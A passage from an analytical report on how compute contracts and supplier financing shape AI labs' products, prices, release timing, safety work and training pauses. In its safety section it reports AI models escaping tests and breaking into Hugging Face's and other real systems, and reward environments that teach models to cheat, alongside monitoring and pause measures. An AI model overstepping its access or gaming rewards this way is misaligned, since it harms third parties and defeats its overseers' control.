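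That case meets the third grade of evidence, because the court found that the supplier's pressure had changed what the customer bought. There is no comparable finding about an AI lab. Winstar also depended on Lucent's credit to stay in business, while Anthropic has a lot of cash. OpenAI is more exposed to such pressure because it expects to spend much more than it earns until 2030. According to Reuters, Anthropic has still warned that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect its access to compute.

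### The case for paying in stages

Investors paid in stages long before anyone built AI data centres, so that they could stop if a business was failing. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995), Paul Gompers studied 794 companies backed by venture capital and found that investors checked on companies more often, through more frequent funding rounds, when those companies had few physical assets and spent heavily on research. Both traits make it harder for an investor to recover its money after a failure.

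Banks also charge more when a borrower becomes riskier. The interest rate on Anthropic's $15 billion credit line from a group of banks depends on the company's credit rating, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The rate is 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark for an A rating and 1.25 points above it for the lowest investment-grade rating. Broadcom's four-point increase follows the same principle but is much larger.

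Conditions can protect the lab too. Amazon's contract allowed OpenAI to ask a court to force Amazon to pay, and the parent company guaranteed the payment. If OpenAI had listed its shares and met the other conditions, Amazon could not have backed out just because it had changed its mind about OpenAI or wanted a lower price.

This defence is convincing for revenue targets, which help an investor judge whether a lab can probably repay it. It is less convincing when the investor pays a lab to use the investor's own products, because the investor profits from those sales even if the products are a poor choice for the lab. Such a payment may still be a harmless discount if the lab can easily afford to refuse it. Anthropic has said that money from its listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding, which implies that relying on suppliers for finance had limited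 both.

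## Effects on products, prices and release dates

The terms of Google's and Broadcom's financing reward Anthropic for earning revenue. A lab can raise its revenue quickly by using more of its chips to serve customers, but that leaves fewer chips for developing its next model. This choice affects which products the lab offers, what it charges and when it releases a model.

### What each use of compute earns

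Serving paying customers brings in money immediately. Free users pay nothing, though some later subscribe, and OpenAI now shows them advertisements. Training and research earn nothing until they produce a model that people will pay for, but Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers and increase revenue, according to The Indian Express (2026).

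A training run occupies a large block of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Serving customers never stops, but a lab can spread that work over many chips, as the newsletter longyield explains. Demand peaks at certain hours, so a lab that can move chips between uses may have some to spare for research when demand is low.

The table shows how Anthropic divided its compute spending in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic reported the totals and the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the maximum cost of serving free users and counted the rest as training, research and internal use.

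| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.14 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. A year later it earned $6.84, and the surplus paid for a large part of its research.

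### Do commitments push labs from research to sales?

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, while the share of its compute going to training, research and internal use was about 15 percentage points higher than a year earlier. If large commitments pushed a lab from research towards sales, that share should have fallen as the commitments grew.

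Anthropic also had more demand from customers than it could meet, and it evidently gave up sales to keep its research going. At the average rate, moving a tenth of its research compute, or $593 million, to paying customers would have brought in about $4 billion more revenue in six months. The real gain would have been smaller, because the extra customers might have paid less and some of the chips might not have suited the work.

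This is good evidence that commitments had not crowded out research at Anthropic by mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about the future, because most of the payments had not yet begun and Anthropic had plenty of cash. *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill reached $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Revenue growth slowed in the same quarter. If the bills keep rising faster than sales, Anthropic will have a stronger reason to move chips from research to customers.

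The research figure also combines long-term experiments, the training of the next coding model and the use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff. If a lab dropped every experiment without an obvious commercial use and used the chips to train its next product, the research share would stay the same.

A large bill might even lead a lab to do more research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A lab that believes this would be reluctant to take chips from research, even if it needed more revenue.

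In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), argued that revenue directly tracks available compute. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, which was about $10 billion per gigawatt of compute in each year. Friar believes more compute would have brought in customers faster. But causation could also run the other way, since OpenAI orders more compute when it expects more customers. Friar does not say how much of the compute went to research.

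### Three effects on release dates

Compute can affect a release date in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- **Shortage.** A lab delays a model because it has too few chips to train it or serve it.
- **Paid-for compute.** A lab releases a model sooner because it needs revenue to cover chips it has already promised to pay for.
- **A supplier's product plans.** The date depends on when a supplier wants to launch a product or can host the model.

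A lab that releases a model in the week that new chips arrive may have been waiting for the chips or hurrying to earn back their cost, and the release date alone isn't enough to tell which. Delays can also have nothing to do with compute. Anthropic, for example, postponed a training run for more than a month for security reasons.

The best evidence is for the effects of compute shortages, because labs cited shortages as a reason for their decisions at the time. In 2026, Greg Brockman said OpenAI's "hard decisions" included "what products we actually scale", and he doubted that the shortage would ease soon, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. But a shortage alone is not evidence of a supplier's influence.

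### The staggered release of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on February 27, 2025. Developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got it first. According to Quartz, Altman wrote that OpenAI had wanted to give it to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan that day, "but we've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs". GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia sells. Altman promised to add tens of thousands of them the following week and extend the release then, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025).

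GPT‑4.5 cost developers $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $150 per million tokens of output, which was 30 and 15 times the price of the earlier GPT-4o. Altman attributed the staged release to a shortage. His explanation is convincing because he gave it on the day of the release and it reflected badly on OpenAI's planning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls the release a research preview and sets out the schedule without mentioning a shortage. A lab might also release a model in stages to find problems among a small group of users, or to give its highest-paying subscribers something extra.

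The chip shortage delayed GPT-4.5 by about a week for Plus subscribers. Altman blamed the shortage on surges in growth that were hard to predict. There is no sign that a supplier held back chips to pressure OpenAI.

OpenAI warned on the same day that it might not offer GPT-4.5 to developers for long, because it had to balance serving current models with building future ones. In April it announced that developers would lose access on July 14. A spokesperson said this was "to prioritize building future models", according to a TechCrunch report republished by Ammon News. Paying ChatGPT users kept the model. OpenAI was moving compute from customers to research, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim about commitments were true.

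OpenAI might have withdrawn GPT-4.5 even if it had had plenty of chips. It offered developers GPT-4.1 as a replacement, saying the model was much cheaper and about as good or better in key areas. Engadget's *OpenAI is phasing out GPT-4.5 for developers* (2025) also treats the lower running cost as important to the decision. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, pointed out that o1, an earlier model that reasons step by step, did better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. He concluded that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, was no longer the best use of compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025).

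### Products OpenAI postponed or closed

Altman declared a "code red" at the start of December 2025 because of competition from Google's Gemini 3, and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI paused its work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse, and encouraged employees to change teams temporarily, according to internal memos described by Asianet Newsable (2025). The team changes suggest that staff time was scarcer than chips.

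OpenAI postponed advertising and shopping tools, which would both have brought in money, while it was planning to spend more than $1 trillion on compute. This suggests that it cared more about keeping its users than about raising revenue quickly. The two aims overlap, however, because users who leave for Gemini do not pay OpenAI or see its advertisements.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, its app for generating videos. A spokesperson gave growing demand for compute as part of the reason and said that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robots. OpenAI had reasons to close the app even without a compute shortage, because Sora's downloads had been falling and the company was turning its attention to coding and business products.

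### Advertising in ChatGPT

The pause on advertising was short. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 16, 2026) that it would test advertisements in the United States for adults using the free version or Go, an $8-a-month plan. It said advertising would let more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". It did not mention the cost of compute, but a free service needs usage limits largely because each answer costs money to produce.

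The day after the announcement, Altman was more direct and cited the immense cost of the infrastructure needed to run AI, according to Storyboard18 (2026). In 2024, he had called advertising a "last resort". Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted more varied sources of revenue before a possible stock market listing.

By the end of August, advertising was bringing in an annualized $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so this was about $1 per user per year. It was about 2 percent of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Advertising may grow a lot, but so far it does much more to offset the cost of free users than to pay for new data centres.

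Compute costs very probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to show advertisements. It is much less clear that the company's long-term commitments did. A lab that rented all its chips by the hour would still have to pay to answer hundreds of millions of free users, and might well have turned to advertising too.

### Anthropic's usage limits and prices

When Anthropic announced a new compute agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it said its rapid growth had made Claude slower and less reliable for users of its free, Pro, Max and Team plans, especially at peak hours. It expected meaningful new capacity from Amazon within three months and nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year.

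A lab that is short of chips has a reason to limit subscribers before customers who pay per request. A subscriber who doubles their use of Claude costs Anthropic more without paying more, while a business that pays per request brings in more revenue as its use grows. In the same period, Anthropic removed its programming tool, Claude Code, from the Pro plan and restored it 24 hours later, according to the newsletter The Bleeding Edge.

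In May, Anthropic signed its contract for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and doubled its usage limits. Tech Jacks Solutions and one other source link the higher limits to the new capacity. Both sources are weak, but their explanation fits Anthropic's statement from April. Anthropic also admitted to "engineering missteps", so software problems probably caused some of the poor performance that users blamed on a lack of chips.

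Anthropic has lowered its prices, although a company that cannot meet demand would normally raise them. It said that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost customers about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25 percent. Anthropic attributed both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency and said it had preserved its profit margins. If a model needs fewer chips for each task, a lab can charge less and still serve more customers with the same equipment.

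Competition is another likely reason. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, had risen tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Some of Anthropic's largest customers were also encouraging staff to use in-house tools.

Anthropic might also want to build up demand before much of its new capacity arrives in 2027. It will have to pay for most of that capacity whether or not it uses it, so charging less would be better than leaving chips idle. If so, take-or-pay contracts would be affecting its prices, but Anthropic has not given this as a reason.

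### Fitting the work to the chips

Anthropic says it matches each task to the best-suited of its chips. According to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, the company has also invested in its own compilers, which translate code into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* names Amazon as its main training partner.

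A chip's memory and the speed of its connections affect how large a model it can run efficiently. A lab that relies on one supplier may therefore design its models around that supplier's hardware. Amazon and Google affect how Anthropic writes and runs its software, but there is no public evidence that Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs have changed Claude's abilities or release dates.

Colossus 1, where SpaceX rented capacity to Anthropic, is a clearer example of how a supplier's hardware can affect what a lab does with it. The data centre contains several generations of Nvidia chips. During training, thousands of chips have to finish each step together, so the newer chips have to wait for the older, slower ones. This matters much less in serving, where a small group of chips can answer a request without waiting for the rest. The capacity Anthropic rented was therefore better suited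 to serving customers than to training a new model. SpaceX had moved its own main training work to the newer Colossus 2, according to a report by the investment firm Mirae Asset that Tom's Hardware cites.

Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its best models on premium chips and serves large volumes of routine requests on cheaper ones. Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) presents the first results for Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed for serving. In a public benchmark, Jalapeño produced more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems in the comparison. The chip could help OpenAI negotiate for serving capacity, but OpenAI still needs other companies' chips to train its largest models.

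### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

A change of chip supplier reportedly delayed a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to launch R2, its next reasoning model, in May, but could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese officials had encouraged the lab to use those chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei's for running the trained model.

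The report, which relied on unnamed sources, also attributed the delay to training data that took longer than expected to prepare. Earlier press reports said DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance. DeepSeek might therefore have missed its release date even with chips it knew well.

DeepSeek released V3.1 later that August, V3.2 in December 2025 and a preview of V4 in April 2026. V3.1 could answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, so DeepSeek no longer needed a separate reasoning model. This makes it hard to say how long the trouble with Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek. V4 can run on Huawei's chips, which suggests DeepSeek kept adapting its models to them after the failed training run.

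If the report is right, DeepSeek had chips, but not enough that it could use for training. Anthropic and OpenAI could have the same problem if they relied on an unfamiliar chip for an important training run before testing it thoroughly.

### Launches that depend on one cloud

Microsoft launched Bing with GPT-4 in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name. This is the best example of a supplier's product plans determining when the public could first use a model, but no published evidence shows that OpenAI changed its release date because of Bing.

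Microsoft's exclusivity agreement with OpenAI kept Amazon from selling OpenAI's models through Bedrock until April 2026. Customers could already get the models from OpenAI or on Azure, so the agreement delayed one sales channel but not their release.

OpenAI's obligation to release first on Azure, or a contract term requiring parity between clouds, could delay a launch on every platform. A joint launch is weak evidence of such a delay, because companies often announce products together for publicity. An internal message showing that a finished model was held back until a partner's cloud was ready would be much stronger evidence, but none has become public.

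## Effects on safety work and decisions to pause

A lab can launch products faster if it gives its safety teams less compute or less time. Several people who worked at OpenAI or sat on its board say the company did this. But OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped or postponed training because of safety and security concerns, when both had promised their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

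In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after setting it up.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team's share had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation put the share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. OpenAI had not said how it would spread the compute over the four years, so it might have planned to provide most of it later, but it closed the team before doing so.

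The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. If the promise meant a fifth of the 2023 capacity, or 0.04 gigawatts, it would have been about 2 percent of the later total.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He blamed OpenAI's leaders, with whom he had long disagreed about priorities. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. The complaints were about how OpenAI's leaders divided the chips they had, though a larger supply from Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, might have eased the shortage.

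### Testimony about products and safety reviews

Four former insiders gave evidence about OpenAI's safety culture in Musk's lawsuit. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that OpenAI became more focused on products while she worked there. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, described a dispute over a safety review. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model did not need approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft, but the company's top lawyer did not confirm this when she checked with him. Keach Hagey had reported the same episode in 2025 and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

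The former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley mainly blamed Altman. They had stopped trusting what he told the board, including what he said about safety reviews. In a 2024 essay in The Economist, they also blamed the lab's financial incentives, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". That criticism applies to investors as well as managers, but it is not specific to Microsoft or any other supplier.

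These witnesses knew OpenAI well, but they were not neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after trying to remove Altman, and Murati has since founded a rival lab. Their evidence is stronger on particular events that other people could confirm or deny, such as Murati's exchange with the lawyer, than on why OpenAI changed. Of the lapses the former directors complained about, only Microsoft's unreviewed test in India directly involved a supplier.

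### Two resignations and a faster pace of testing

Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned that September, warning about the danger of advanced AI. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. He therefore blamed rivals more than Anthropic's managers and did not accuse a supplier.

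David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to the news site Digital Market Reports (2026), he called OpenAI's culture "broken", which places the fault inside the company. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Other reports suggest that testing had trouble keeping up with development. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) says that OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models as competition grew. Until July 2026, it often ran several evaluations at once, which produced more data than employees could easily follow. That month, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

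Anthropic admits to a similar problem in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By spring 2026, it was creating reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. These are the settings in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, and a faulty one can teach the model to cheat. Some of Anthropic's human reviewers also dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors about faulty environments. Anthropic does not say whether customers, rivals or its own plans set the pace.

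Enforcing rules against customers can also cost a lab money. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. Because Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, it has a financial reason to investigate slowly, although nobody has shown that it does. Some of the violations may also have nothing to do with safety.

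### What Anthropic and OpenAI paused

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month. It wanted stronger protection against theft of its intellectual property and the model's weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company described a delay to pre-training, the first stage of training, although the headline suggests that it stopped a run in progress.

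The other pauses followed accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic checked its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The table lists the main pauses.

| Lab | What it paused | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pre-training of a new frontier model, for more than a month | Sales of existing models |
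| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks, and some cybersecurity tests | Most of this training, and the tests, had resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products |
| OpenAI, from August 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, still on hold on August 18 | As above |
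| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its newest models, until it had added safeguards | OpenAI's review of its models' past activity |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for the summer slowdown. Early evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI stopped Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and moved safety research to the new systems first. Fortune (2026) confirms that work on customer products continued. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

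OpenAI paused again in September, after more reports of its agents behaving unexpectedly. It expected it might have to "hit pause" again as the technology developed, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*.

### How much the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system needs extra compute equal to about 20 percent of the compute used to run the models it monitors in training or tests. OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters that the company would meet higher safety standards even if this slowed its internal development, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

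In April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers moved from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safety work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about four weeks. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and removed those until it had fixed them.

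All this happened while Anthropic's purchase commitments grew almost fivefold and OpenAI's were even larger. So a lab with very large commitments can still pause for several weeks, and no published account describes a supplier or investor objecting.

These pauses are weaker evidence about whether labs would accept longer ones. Both labs had other uses for their chips, so by the earlier formula such a delay adds little to the cost of their commitments. Anthropic also had a strong business reason to protect its weights, since a thief could run the model without paying to develop it. The summer pauses came after embarrassing accidents, when both companies were preparing to sell shares and had a reason to reassure the public.

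The two labs also slowed down at about the same time, so neither did so while its main rival continued at full speed. Anthropic's delay to pre-training is a better test of slowing down alone, because the company did not announce it until the prospectus, but its effect is hard to measure. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145 percent to 45 percent in the third quarter, but thezvi attributes its difficulties to the quality of its models, rules on data retention and strong competition, including from Astra. If that is right, OpenAI took customers from Anthropic with a model whose training it had partly paused.

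### Delaying training and withholding a finished model

A lab that delays training can use the chips to serve customers or run other research. It loses revenue only later, when the new model would have been ready. The delay also postpones any risk that the new model will escape or be stolen.

Withholding a finished model costs more in the short run, because the lab has already paid to train it and could start selling it at once. It also removes less of the danger, because the weights are on the lab's computers, where a thief could copy them, and employees may already be using the model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes a model that Anthropic planned to use only internally, although it was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of its strongest models at the time. Even without a public release, such a model could help the lab build the next one.

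A lab may withhold a model only partially, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In April 2026 it announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and gave access to selected partners. An unauthorized group gained access through a contractor the same day, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Seven weeks later Anthropic planned to release models with similar abilities to all its customers because it had made "swift progress" on safeguards (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026)).

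Anthropic gave up some early sales by restricting access to Mythos, but the restrictions may also have helped its business. Fortune (2026) quoted one security researcher who thought the approach would appeal to companies' security chiefs, and another, Richard Whaling, who suspected that Anthropic had motives besides safety. A shortage of chips would have been another reason to limit the number of users.

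By November Anthropic was selling two versions of the same underlying model. Observer reported that it offered Fable 5.2 generally and Mythos 5.2 only to organizations it had vetted. A lab that can do this can earn revenue from a model without fully releasing it.

The cost of either kind of delay would grow over time. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That share was about $13.6 billion. A six-month halt to new releases would have cost Anthropic only part of it, because many customers would have kept using the older models. But those who left for a rival might not have returned.

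### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains", as NDTV and Hürriyet Daily News reported. These warnings do not prove that Anthropic would refuse to pause. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects, so its directors have legal room to accept a loss for the sake of safety.

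Anthropic has nevertheless weakened its promise to pause training. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards its models require to their abilities. The first version, from September 2023, included a pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safety measures were already in place, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

Anthropic had also promised to define its fourth level of safety before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing everything it had promised for the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. The original promise also covered detailed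 tests for warning signs, which the new policy left out.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge to stop with two conditions for considering a pause: it would have to be leading the field, and the risk of catastrophe would have to be significant. A lab in second place would not meet the first condition, however dangerous its model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed the change to competition and did not mention suppliers or payments. He argued that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone if rivals kept going.

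Anthropic repeated the argument in June, days after filing confidentially for its stock market listing. It wrote that everyone would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). But it would pause only if the other leading labs verifiably did so too. In Fudan University's summary of the reasoning, a lab that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making AI development as a whole much safer.

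That sentence contains two claims. The first is that a pause would hurt the lab, and a large compute bill could increase that harm. The second is that a pause would do little good because less careful labs would soon reach the same abilities. A lab with no bills could believe the second claim. Both claims are convenient for a company that wants to keep growing, and neither applies to every kind of pause. A lab that pauses because its own model might escape or thieves might steal the weights removes a danger it created, whatever its rivals do. Most of the pauses in 2026 were of this kind.

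### Proposals to slow every lab

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The letter suggests that many of the labs' employees would accept a slower pace if everyone kept to it, though it does not prove that competition alone prevents the labs from slowing down.

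Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were not enough. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought the labs had not used the extra time to add serious preventive controls. Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from a slowdown across the field, which it says needs government and industry to coordinate. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company but would not do the rest of the pacing alone.

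Amodei called for a slower pace in September. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would make every frontier lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A lab that withholds a model from the public can still use it for research, and the law would delay that use.

Such a wait would probably harm a lab less than a ban on training or sales of the same length. During the wait, the lab could use its chips to serve customers and continue research with older models. It would lose some of the speedup that the new model could bring to its research, and this loss could be large at Anthropic, whose business plan relies on AI improving AI.

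Anthropic may be close to the situation Amodei had in mind. On November 10 it told investors to treat one threshold in its scaling policy as already met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The threshold is met when the company observes AI doubling the normal pace of progress or expects it to. Reaching it calls for further safety measures, such as wider monitoring. Anthropic's founders also told investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI's abilities.

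### Are the commitments or the competitors to blame?

The argument against compute commitments is that a lab ordering compute years ahead is betting that it will not have to stop, and the contracts will hurt it financially if it does. Anthropic warned that slow growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default, because many of its costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A long pause would have the same effect.

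Defenders of the contracts reply that competition would discourage a pause anyway, because a lab that rented its chips by the hour would lose customers to a rival with a better model. To separate the effect of the contracts from that of competition, suppose a lab earns 100 a year if no lab pauses, 60 if it pauses alone and 90 if all labs pause. The table shows what the lab has left after paying for compute, ignoring its other costs.

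| | Revenue | Left after a fixed bill of 30 | Left after a fixed bill of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lab pauses | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| The lab pauses alone | 60 | 30 | −10 |
| All labs pause | 90 | 60 | 20 |

Pausing alone costs the lab 40 regardless of the size of its bill, including 30 because rivals keep going. The lab could absorb that loss with the smaller bill, but to pay the larger one it would need savings of at least 10, a loan, a new investor or a supplier willing to wait. If all labs paused, it could pay either bill.

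Anthropic has enough savings for now, so fear of losing customers explains its reluctance to pause better than fear of default does. OpenAI is closer to the right-hand column because it still needs investors' money to pay its bills.

The timing also suggests that competition was the main cause. The Superalignment team failed to get the chips it wanted in 2023 and 2024, before OpenAI signed its largest compute contracts. Anthropic also changed its scaling policy in 2025 before making most of its purchase commitments. The cause of its February 2026 change is less clear. Anthropic had only $55 billion of purchase commitments at the end of 2025, but that was about 12 times its revenue for the year. Kaplan's explanation may be complete, or the company may have preferred to talk about competitors rather than its financial commitments.

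Commitments could also make competition worse. If every lab has paid for more chips than it can use, each has a reason to cut prices and release models sooner to win customers from the others. A lab's loss from pausing alone might then rise from 40 to 50 or 60. In that case, competition would have been weaker without the contracts.

A binding rule like Amodei's would help show whether competition or the bills are the main obstacle to waiting. Labs held back mainly by competition would probably accept a wait that also applied to their rivals, while labs held back mainly by their bills would probably still ask for exemptions or for relief from their suppliers. A lab might also resist the rule for other reasons, such as a belief that its models are safe, so its arguments would matter as well as its position.

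Changes to compute contracts could also help test whether bills affect a lab's willingness to pause. None of the known exit terms in Anthropic's largest compute contracts covers a safety pause. If a supplier agreed to suspend payments during a pause and the lab then became more willing to stop, that would be good evidence that the bill had influenced its decisions. Anthropic will also be able to give notice on its SpaceX contracts from early 2027, which would lower its bills without changing what its rivals do. Records of a decision to pause would be more direct evidence, especially if they showed whether managers had shortened the pause after looking at a competitor's release date or the company's cash forecast.

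## Governments and safety rules acting through compute suppliers

A government that cannot persuade a lab to change a policy could threaten the lab's suppliers instead. In 2026 the US defence department tried this with Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Researchers have proposed that suppliers also help enforce safety rules, by checking who rents large amounts of compute and refusing service to developers that break the rules.

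### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

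The Pentagon had little leverage as a customer. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Amodei had also offered to help the department switch to another company's models.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military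 "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### What the order would have required

Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between Anthropic and the military. To keep their military business, they would have had to stop renting chips to Anthropic and stop selling Claude, even to civilian customers. Nvidia would have faced the same choice over any military business it had.

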